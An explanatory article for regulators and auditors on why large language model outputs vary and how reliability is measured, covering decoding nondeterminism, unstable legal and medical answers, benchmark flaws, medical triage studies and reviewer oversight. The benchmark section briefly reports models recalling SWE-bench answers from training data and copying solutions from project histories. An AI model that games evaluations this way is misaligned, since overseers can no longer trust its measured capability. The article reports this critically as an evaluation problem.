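# Trust and predictability of large language model outputs in high-stakes use: what regulators and auditors need to know

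## What must a regulator be able to predict about a language model's output?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, after which it can summarise records, answer questions, draft letters and write software. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Hospitals, law firms, banks and public agencies now use them for work in which a mistake can harm someone's health, finances or legal rights.

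A regulator who approves a language model tool has to predict outputs it has not yet produced. This is easy with a pocket calculator, because the same input always gives the same output and anyone can inspect the rule behind it, but neither is true of a language model in ordinary use.

### How a model produces text

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

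$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Another program, the decoder, picks one token, usually at random, weighted by the probabilities. The decoder adds that token to the text, and the calculation repeats with the longer text.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary, work through a toy case. A customer-service system has received a refund request, and only four next tokens are possible, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The temperature alone changes the odds:

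| Next step | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At a temperature of 1, the system would look up the order in about 64 runs out of 100 and deny the refund in about two, even if nothing about the customer had changed. A single token can matter this much because everything after it depends on it. No one can list all the possible outputs and check them beforehand. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ possible 20-token continuations.

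### Why the same question can get different answers

Setting the temperature to zero is the obvious way to make a model give the same output for the same input, but it often fails. Softmax cannot divide by zero, so the software treats this setting as a special case and always takes the highest-scoring token, which removes the random draw.

A language model can give different outputs for the same prompt because of how computers round numbers. They keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives an extreme example. A computer that adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$ returns 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts $10^{20}$ from $10^{20}$ first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. A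 model performs vast numbers of additions for every token. A shared server processes different users' requests together in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of those additions. Most of the resulting differences are too small to matter. But when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher, and the outputs differ from that point on.

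Thinking Machines Lab sent the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the same prompt, asking about Richard Feynman, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company switched to calculation routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. These routines are slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, the job took 42 seconds with them instead of 26.

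Some variation in a model's output is harmless, such as writing "New York City" instead of "Queens", but variation can also change the answer to a legal question. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) drew 500 hard questions from real court cases and asked leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which party should win. Even at temperature zero, the models sometimes picked a different party when asked exactly the same question again.

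Newer products also give different answers to the same prompt. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) tested fourteen commercial deployments, each a single model accessed through one provider's service, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Each of 70 prompts asked the model to read public documents on blood glucose meters and label a regulatory requirement "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine". Suzuki sent each prompt five times a day on two days. Twelve of the fourteen deployments changed their label on at least one prompt. On one prompt, five runs of Claude Opus 5.5 on the same day produced one "Satisfied", one "Not satisfied" and three "Cannot determine" labels. Across all 70 prompts, that model's label changed on 11, and the passages it quoted as evidence changed on 23.

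Requiring temperature zero would have affected only two of these fourteen deployments. Eight rejected the setting, and Google's four accept it but ignore it, according to Google's documentation. One of the remaining two still changed its label on four prompts at temperature zero.

Suzuki works for a company that built the fully repeatable pipeline the paper offers as an alternative, and nobody outside the company has reproduced the pipeline yet. But one of the controlled tests is persuasive. It used an open-weight model on a single server, with eight senders at once. With batch-independent arithmetic on, 350 outputs were identical to those from one-at-a-time runs. With it off and everything else equal, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts, and the label varied on five.

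Variation between identical runs makes audits harder to interpret. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites measurements of a clinical agent, an LLM system that takes actions as well as writing text. When the same prompt was run twice, the agent's action differed in 8.7% of pairs, ranging from 2.2% for escalation to intensive care to 17.9% for caution over controlled substances. If an auditor changed a patient's stated race and the opioid decision flipped in 10% of cases, the flips would be no evidence of bias, because decisions about controlled substances differed more often than that when the prompt stayed the same.

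### Accuracy, reliability, predictability and trust

Even perfect repeatability is not enough, because a model can repeat a mistake. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes a test in which three LLMs had to select genes that passed a statistical threshold. They returned almost the same list every time, but in some conditions that list had no genes in common with the reference analysis.

Accuracy is the share of outputs that are right on a set of test cases. Reliability is how consistently a system gives acceptable outputs across repeated runs, changed wording and changed conditions. Predictability is how well someone can tell, in advance or at the moment of output, whether a given output will be right. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) counts predictability as one part of reliability, which is a reasonable choice for designing metrics. For oversight,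 it is useful to separate the two, because a system can fail on the same cases every day while no one can predict whether it will fail on a new one.

An accuracy score can also hide unreliable behaviour. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran clinical agents five times on identical tasks in a simulated patient-record system. With Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 0.7, the agent placed orders on 43 tasks, and on all 43 the orders differed between runs. The benchmark marked 22 of those tasks as failed in all five runs, so their scores did not show the variation. The study used small models that a hospital could run on its own machines, so these rates are weak evidence about the strongest systems, but the scoring method can hide differences between runs with any model.

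Trust is an attitude of the person using the tool. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes it as a willingness to give a system the benefit of the doubt, and distinguishes it from reliance, the readiness to depend on the system. A regulator cares mostly about what people do. In practical terms, trust is justified when reliance matches the system's actual performance, so that a doctor acts on the output when it is right and sets it aside when it is wrong. A doctor who accepts wrong outputs is over-relying on the system, and one who rejects right outputs is under-relying on it.

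*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) argues that people who accept everything from an accurate system may get good results but are merely complying with it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) goes further and counts trust as warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. On that view, a clerk who trusts a tool because it writes fluently has unwarranted trust, even if the tool is good. The stricter test seems right for oversight, because an update could make the answers worse but leave them just as fluent, and the clerk would keep trusting them.

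How much predictability matters depends on the use. A use is high-stakes when a wrong output can seriously harm someone and the harm is either likely to happen before anyone notices the error or hard to undo. The same model can suggest restaurants and drug doses, but only its use for drug doses needs a regulator's oversight.

### The model and the system around it

Few people use a language model on its own. A deployed system combines the model with standing instructions, retrieved documents, software tools, automatic checks and often a human reviewer, each of which can raise or lower the quality of the output.

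*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) uses an older experiment to illustrate the gap between a model's reliability and that of the system it is part of. GPT-4 had to plan how to rearrange toy blocks, and alone it produced valid plans for 40 of 100 problems. When a conventional program checked each plan and sent faulty ones back for revision, 88 of 100 ended up valid. The choice of checker mattered a great deal, because when GPT-4 itself judged the plans in another set-up, it accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones. A regulator who knew only the model's 40% success rate would badly misjudge the system that included the program, and knowing only that a checker reviews every plan could lead them to misjudge the one that used GPT-4 as judge.

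Systems can also fail when every part seems to work. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The model presents it as current, the technician accepts it, and a wrong action follows. How much a model's output varies can also depend on the service used to access it. Suzuki sent the same 70 prompts to the same version of Claude Haiku 4.5 through two services. The full output varied on 31 prompts through Anthropic's service and on two through Amazon's.

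Regulators usually judge the system in its intended use, although some laws also place duties on the model's supplier. A provider's test results for the model are therefore useful background, but they can't replace evidence about a hospital's or agency's own set-up. Pan and colleagues want measured results for the exact configuration in use, and new tests of the affected parts whenever someone changes a prompt, model, tool or workflow.

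### Two tools with the same accuracy

Suppose a benefits agency tries out two tools on 1,000 claims, and each gets 950 right. On accuracy they tie at 95%.

Suppose two tools each process 1,000 claims for an agency and get 50 wrong. Tool A's errors are all among the 100 claims that involve foreign income, so the agency can send those 100 to a caseworker and let the other 900 through. Tool B's errors can fall anywhere, and the claims it gets wrong look like any others. To catch all 50, the caseworker has to check all 1,000 claims, so the tool saves the agency very little. If the agency can only afford 100 checks and picks claims at random, it will catch five errors on average and let 45 through.

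The caseworker's job also differs. With tool A, half the claims contain an error, compared with one in twenty with tool B. A caseworker who has just approved a long run of good answers from tool B is probably not reading the next one very closely.

Tool A has an advantage only if the agency can identify the pattern in its errors before anyone knows the outcomes. A determined analyst can find some description that fits any 50 errors afterwards, so the agency should check that the pattern holds on new claims before it lets 900 of them through without review. Making tool B repeatable would not give it the same advantage, because it could make the same 50 errors on every run and the agency still couldn't predict which new claims it would get wrong.

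### How engineers handle the same problem

Conventional safety engineering puts a lot of effort into building tool A. In a failure mode and effects analysis, engineers record how each part of a design can fail, what would cause the failure, how to detect it and what would limit the damage. Rabanser and colleagues give examples from wider practice. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires flight-critical software to execute deterministically and has a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission models thousands of possible failure modes in reactors. These methods give the regulator a list of the expected kinds of failure and a limit on how often the worst should happen, both before certification, but they can't predict which flight will go wrong.

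Pan and colleagues think much of this toolkit can carry over to AI. In their account, a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions, and evidence, which is valid only under those conditions. That seems a sensible minimum, but each part is harder to supply for a language model. Engineers can list the ways a valve fails, such as sticking open or shut, but nobody has a comparable list for a model with billions of numerical parameters. The operating conditions include anything a person might type, and the evidence may no longer apply after the next software update.

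Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved far less than accuracy. Waiting for better models may therefore not solve the reliability problem.

A regulator therefore has to find out how often a system fails, on which cases, and why. The failure rate, which is the same for tools A and B, bears on whether to allow the use at all. The agency needs to know which cases fail so that it can decide where to put its caseworkers. The cause matters because conditions change. If tool A makes errors on foreign income because it drops the currency column when it reads a scanned table, the agency can test a fix and can expect trouble with other scanned tables too. If nobody knows the cause, the agency has only a pattern that held in the trial, and it will have to check after every update whether the errors now occur on different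 cases.

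## Why do test scores and human intuition fail to show where a model will go wrong?

Developers usually describe a model's ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers. A benchmark score estimates how often the model fails on questions like those in the test, but it can't show which of a hospital's patients or an agency's claimants will get a wrong answer. Users tend to guess where the model will fail from their own sense of what should be easy, and they are often wrong.

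### What an average leaves out

A benchmark score is a weighted average:

$$\text{score} = \sum_x p(x)\,t(x)$$

A model's test score is the share of the test's questions it answers correctly, so it depends on the mix of questions as well as on the model. Suppose a model gets 98% of routine benefit claims right but only 60% of claims that involve foreign income. On a test where one claim in ten involves foreign income, it scores 94.2%. In an office near a border, where half the claims involve foreign income, the same model gets 79% right. Neither figure shows a caseworker whether the model is right about a particular claim.

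Test designers choose their mix of questions to suit their own purposes. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, for example, deliberately used hard legal questions, so the rate at which the models they tested switched sides is a poor estimate of the rate in routine legal work.

An average can also leave out the worst failures. In *Beyond accuracy*, a July 2026 comparison of twelve models on a medical assessment task, several models made no errors in the runs they finished but failed outright on at least one of their three runs. Anyone who saw only a completed run would have ranked them among the best. The paper also cites a re-evaluation of leading models in which 83% of single-run rankings put at least one pair of models in a different order from the ranking based on the majority result over three runs.

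A good score on one task is also weak evidence of how a model will do on another, even when both use the same data. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) asked four models to predict one column of a table from the others, with no examples to learn from. They used 31 tables on subjects including medicine, finance and transport, and made 316 tasks by changing which column the models had to predict. They scored the predictions on each task by AUROC, which measures how well they separate the cases where the outcome occurred from those where it didn't (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

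GPT-4o-mini's median score was 0.72, but on many datasets it scored above 0.9 on some tasks and worse than chance on others. Differences between tasks built on the same dataset accounted for 81% of the variance in its scores, and differences between datasets accounted for only 19%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share between datasets was 13%. A hospital that has checked that a model can predict readmissions from its records has therefore learned little about whether the model can predict complications from the same records.

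Some of this spread arises because some columns are hard to predict by any method. To allow for that, Ren and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on labelled data and divided the language model's score by the conventional model's. The dataset explained 53% of the variance in this relative score for GPT-4o-mini, so the model does seem better at some subjects than others. The absolute score matters more for approving a use, because a wrong prediction harms a patient whether or not a better method existed, though a researcher who wants to understand language models might prefer the relative one.

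The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and the spread may be narrower for current models. Unless someone shows that it is, each prediction task needs its own trial.

### Faulty answer keys and leaked answers

A score is also less reliable if the answer key is wrong or the model has already seen it. SWE-bench Verified, a programming test widely used in the industry, had both problems.

The benchmark contains 500 problems from open-source software projects. The model receives the code and a description of a fault, and writes a fix. Automatic tests that the model can't see check whether the fix works. OpenAI created this version in 2024 to remove bad problems from an earlier set, and had three expert engineers review every candidate problem.

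OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company rechecked the benchmark. It selected the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). Those 82 make up 16% of the whole benchmark, and the audit did not cover the other 362 problems.

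Most of the flawed tests were too narrow. One problem was to change a program that draws diagrams of code. Its hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, but the problem description didn't mention that name, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test questions or their answers. OpenAI noticed it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 benchmark problems that it had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included information about the setting from the software's later release notes. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and all three reproduced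 material from it. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's ID to give details of the description and the official fix word for word.

Faulty tests lower a model's score and leaked answers raise it, and nobody knows by how much for a given model. The best published score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which could be because models became better at programming or better at recalling the answers.

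OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. The best score on the test's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found that 27.4% were broken, and a separate panel of engineers found 34.1%. This time the errors could raise scores as well as lower them, because some tests were so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company had found that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories instead of working them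 out.

OpenAI sells models that these tests rank, so it has an interest in which tests the industry uses. But it printed its examples in full, so others can check them. Two benchmarks were built carefully for a subject in which a computer can test the answers, yet a large share of the problems reviewed in each had errors. An auditor who receives a score on a medical or legal benchmark could ask for a sample of the marked answers, including those marked correct, and have a specialist mark them again.

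Even when a benchmark's answer key is perfect, its format may not match real use. Many medical benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, which give the model a tidy summary of the relevant facts and a short list of answers that includes the right one. Real patients provide neither. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, published in September 2026, reports that five models scored close to the maximum on questions of this kind, and warns against equating these scores with clinical reliability.

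### What people find easy

Without a better guide, most people assume that a model that can do hard things can also do easy ones. This assumption holds reasonably well for human experts. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested whether it holds for language models.

"Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable" tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023, on five kinds of task: addition, anagrams, city geography, science questions, and text processing such as putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order. Each question came in 15 natural wordings. The study also asked people how hard the questions were, and used their answers to give each question a difficulty score from 0 to 100, the percentage of ordinary people expected to fail it.

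Human expectations of difficulty were a fair guide to the models' average accuracy, which fell as expected difficulty rose. But Zhou and colleagues found almost no safe zone, meaning a level of difficulty low enough that a model practically never fails. The exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model got even 60% right at the easiest level, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. To illustrate the problem for users, the researchers describe models that can add 50-digit numbers but fail when asked to "Add 3913 and 92", and then get it right when someone types "3913 + 92 =".

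Researchers also counted non-answers, meaning refusals and text that did not address the question. Early models produced many of these, but users could at least see that something had gone wrong. After developers trained later models on human feedback to be more helpful, non-answers became much rarer, and plausible wrong answers replaced many of them. The later models also did not reliably abstain more often on harder questions.

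These models are now old, and the study left out models that reason at length before answering or use outside tools. Several newer tests suggest that the mismatch has shrunk in some areas but still exists.

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested whether models follow instructions such as keeping to a given number of words. For that instruction, GPT-5 scored 96.0% on the standard test and 88.0% on a stricter measure that used ten slightly different versions of each request. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, fell from 83.1% to 40.0%. GPT-5 was much steadier, but changes that would seem minor to a person still caused failures that its standard score did not show.

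*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models with human players on word puzzles whose answers must fit a set of letter rules. About 84% of people found "illicit", but models missed it 98.3% of the time. The results for "loll" were nearly the same. This may be because models process text as tokens rather than letters, although the puzzle results don't prove that. Puzzle difficulty was more similar between models than between any model and people, although the two comparisons used somewhat different measures.

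*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which pools many studies of automatic marking of short school answers, found no reliable link between how hard a question is for human markers and how hard it is for models. It measured difficulty by agreement, and found that whether human markers agreed with each other on a question did not predict whether a model would agree with them. Human markers tend to disagree when the marking guide is vague, while models often have trouble with children's spelling, which teachers read easily.

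The results are less contradictory than they look, because the studies measured different things. Zhou and colleagues compared the difficulty of questions within one kind of task, and found that questions harder for people were also harder for models on average. The marking studies measured disagreement over grades. Neither the older nor the newer results support a regulator in assuming that cases can go unchecked because they look simple to a person.

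Models' own difficulty ratings don't reliably show where they will fail either. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models sat a graduate economics exam and, in separate conversations, rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10. They could identify the very hardest problems, but their ratings of the rest barely tracked their own success. Adding an irrelevant detail to a problem cut accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average, and by 21 points on problems that a model otherwise solved at least half the time. Accuracy fell most on the problems that the models had rated easy. Ren and colleagues likewise found that a model's rating of its own skill at a prediction task was a comparatively poor way to forecast its performance.

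### How people choose what to give a model

These mismatches matter because people decide where to use a model. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, start from the observation that someone who tries out a chatbot sees a few answers and generalises from them to questions they haven't asked. The model's real-world accuracy then depends on those guesses. In the formula for the average score, a new set of weights $h(x \mid f)$ replaces the test's weights $p(x)$, where $h$ stands for the questions that people choose to give to model $f$:

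$$\text{accuracy in use} = \sum_x h(x \mid f)\,t(x)$$

A more capable model can make more mistakes in practice because people use it for tasks it can't do. One paper gives the example of two models that both do arithmetic perfectly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user sees that the first model is limited and uses it only for arithmetic, where it never fails. The same user sees the second solve an advanced problem, assumes it can do all mathematics, and gets wrong answers on single-variable calculus.

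Researchers ran an online survey to find out how people generalise from one of a language model's answers to another. Each participant saw a question and estimated the chance that a model would answer it correctly. The participant then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise the estimate. The survey produced 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 benchmark tasks. For most random pairs of questions, participants didn't revise their estimates, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs for which they would. BERT predicted whether someone's belief would change with an AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. People were more likely to revise their estimates after seeing a wrong answer than a right one.

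The last step compared these beliefs with the actual answers of eight models. For each question they calculated

$$\ell_\alpha(y,b) = yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, $b$ is the estimated human belief that it would be right, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily mistakes count. A person with a given $\alpha$ would use the model only when $b$ is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 1$ that threshold is 50%, and with $\alpha = 99$ it is 99%, which suits a use where an error is very costly. After rescaling, the scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

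| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, which matters most where mistakes have serious consequences.

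The evidence for that ranking is weaker than the headline suggests. GPT-4 was still ahead when mistakes carried 90% of the weight. At 99%, it trailed Alpaca, a much weaker model, by 0.013 on a sample of 500 question pairs, and the beliefs came from BERT's predictions rather than directly from people. In that last column, mistakes count 99 times as much as successes, so the score depends almost entirely on the questions the model got wrong and is close to the average doubt people had about them. For both models, people would have put the chance of a right answer on those questions at a little over 60%.

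On that reading, the survey shows only that people were no better at telling which questions GPT-4 would fail than they were for a far weaker model. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and people have had years of practice with chatbots since then, so researchers would need to repeat the survey to know whether people's guesses have improved.

### When members of the public ask for medical advice

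A large randomised study shows how much can go wrong when people use a model that scores well on tests. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a sensible person should consider.

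Participants read a scenario as though it were happening to them, then chose a level of care and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The study randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service (NHS) website. Each group provided 600 responses. The data were collected between August and October 2024, so the models tested are now about two years old.

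The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one while talking to a participant | Chose the right level of care when given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

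Information was lost at two points. First, participants often left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the team read closely, the opening message gave only partial information. Participants then failed to pick out the good suggestions. The models suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and the conditions that participants finally listed were correct only 39% of the time. The models were also inconsistent. When two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one chatbot reply correctly recommended emergency care and the other advised lying down in a dark room.

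Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted the participants' results. They scored the models on 236 questions chosen to match the ten scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The scores were largely unrelated to how participants did, and in several cases a benchmark score above 80% went with a participant score below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, and their results varied much less. Their results on naming conditions had no relationship to those of the human participants.

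The participants weren't ill, and frightened people might behave differently. Newer models may also ask better questions, which would address part of the problem. But the failure came largely from how people and the model interacted, which a test of the model alone can't measure, however good the model gets.

### A consumer health chatbot and its critics

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that gives health guidance, on 7 January 2026. Within weeks, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had tested its advice on how urgently to seek care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 60 case descriptions and made 16 versions of each by varying details such as the patient's race and sex. The chatbot had to answer each of the 960 versions with one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department).

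The study's most quoted finding is that the service recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies. That rate depends heavily on the mix of cases. It represents 33 of 64 responses, all about either a severe asthma attack or a dangerous complication of diabetes, and 28 of the 33 errors came from the 32 asthma responses. In a supplementary test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, the service made no such error in 128 responses. Including those would lower the rate from 52% to 17%.

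Neither percentage is the rate that real patients face, because the cases were not chosen to match the patients who use the service. The useful finding is that the chatbot recognised obvious emergencies but missed one that depended on noticing that a patient was getting worse. In the asthma case, it identified the warning sign, slightly raised carbon dioxide in the blood, but then gave reasons to dismiss it.

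Some other failures would have been very hard to guess. In one case, a 27-year-old patient said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. The service showed its crisis helpline banner in all 16 versions of the case without test results. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on suicide risk, the banner appeared in none of the 16. Measurements such as laboratory results and vital signs had raised overall accuracy in the triage cases from 54.6% to 77.9%, so a tester who looked only at the average would have concluded that adding them was safe.

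Critics objected that the test forced models to choose a letter, whereas a real user would get a paragraph of advice with conditions attached. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reran the 60 cases on six leading models in four formats, keeping the medical information the same. Rewriting the case in a patient's own words and letting the model answer freely made the results slightly worse. Using the patient's wording but forcing a choice of category gave better results than either that version or the original structured prompt. So the 52% depends partly on the format, but the forced choice alone doesn't explain it. A regulator would want results in the format that the public will use.

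Chatbots can also do better than the public service they might replace. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, a small study from November 2025, compared ChatGPT and Gemini with NHS 111 online, the UK public health service's symptom checker. Both chatbots sent all five emergency cases to the emergency department. NHS 111 recommended a call with a nurse for one of them, a sudden rise in eye pressure that can cause blindness. But both chatbots overstated the urgency of a kidney infection that NHS 111 classified correctly.

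Five emergencies are too few to establish an error rate, though the comparison shows that the existing service makes mistakes too. But the NHS checker follows written rules, so an inspector can find the rule that caused its error in the eye case and see which other patients it affects, whereas ChatGPT has no equivalent rule to look up.

### Do reviewers catch the errors that remain?

Newer models generally make fewer mistakes, so readers may object that much of this evidence concerns old models. GPT-5 was far steadier than Qwen3-32B on altered instructions, and the five models in the 2026 genetics test had little room to improve. Part of the rise in coding scores is probably real too, despite the broken tests.

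People often worry that reviewers, like the caseworker checking tool B, will stop looking once errors become rare. The best evidence on reviewers comes from a second experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which people judged whether model outputs were correct. Participants reliably caught wrong answers at very few levels of difficulty: on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check. On hard questions, they could see that the question was hard but still frequently approved wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues call relying on human oversight a hazard where the truth is critical.

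Most of those participants were not experts, and a doctor checking a medical summary has more knowledge to draw on. But experts also struggle to combine their own judgement with a model's. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and another in which doctors using a language model barely outperformed doctors without one. In both studies, the experts with AI did worse than the AI alone, so they must have overruled some of its correct outputs. Relying on a model too little, like the more commonly feared error of relying on it too much, comes from not knowing which outputs to doubt.

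Neither the experiment by Zhou and colleagues nor the studies that Bean and colleagues cite show that people check less as errors become rarer, because none of them is reported to have changed the error rate and watched what reviewers did. The idea is plausible, and a little arithmetic shows how much it would matter. If a model errs at rate $e$ and reviewers catch a share $c$ of its errors, then the share of cases with an uncaught error is

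$$e\,(1-c)$$

Suppose an old model errs in 5% of cases and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, so 2% of cases end with an uncaught error. A new model errs in 1% of cases, but the reviewers get bored and catch only 20% of the errors, which leaves 0.8% of cases with an uncaught error. Even if the reviewers stopped checking altogether, that would rise only to 1%. The upgrade could make things worse only if the reviewers had previously caught more than 80% of errors, and the evidence above gives little reason to think that most reviewers catch that many.

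For a fixed set of cases, better models probably give better results. But the set of cases rarely stays fixed. An agency that trusts the new model may give it three times as many claims. The old model got 20 of 1,000 claims wrong, while the new one gets 24 of 3,000 wrong, and some of the extra claims may be ones the agency would previously have thought too risky. Fewer visible mistakes could well encourage this kind of over-confidence, which Vafa and colleagues describe.

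A second model may not be much help in reviewing the first one's answers. In the genetics test, models from different developers gave identical wrong answers on the hardest questions, perhaps because they learned from the same texts. Similarly, Ren and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's and Llama's scores across tasks tracked each other more closely than either tracked a conventional model's. If two models tend to fail on the same cases, their agreement is weakest as evidence in the cases where the agency needs it.

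An agency can test its own reviewers by slipping cases with known errors into the caseworkers' queue, before and after an upgrade, and counting how many they catch.

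## How is reliability measured, and how much testing does a claim need?

A supplier, an auditor and a caseworker may each call a tool reliable and mean different things. Checking the claim requires deciding what to measure and running enough tests to support the result.

### Consistency, robustness and safety

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University score AI agents on consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, categories they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They use twelve measures that run from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

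Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing when someone repeats the task. Its most important measure is outcome consistency. The tester runs each task several times and works out the share of runs that succeed, $\hat{p}$. The score for the task is

$$(2\hat{p}-1)^2$$

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Suppose an agent handles a refund request correctly in four runs out of five. Then $\hat{p}$ is 0.8, and the score is $(2 \times 0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.36$. That looks harsh for an agent that is right 80% of the time, but at that success rate all five runs succeed only 33% of the time ($0.8^5$). Three successes out of five score 0.04, and five score 1. No successes at all also score 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent.

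The consistency score also depends on the number of runs. If an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task on each run, its score for that task will be close to 0 over thousands of runs but will average 0.20 over five, because successes and failures are often far from evenly split in so few runs. An auditor should compare consistency scores only when the testers used the same number of runs.

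Older figures for this measure are wrong because the preprint's formula gave 0 to every task whose runs didn't all have the same result, so four successes in five runs counted the same as three. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's results website, explains the correction. The scores of 30% to 75% in *New Paper*, the team's announcement of the preprint, predate the correction, and Princeton's *Methodology* page gives the old formula.

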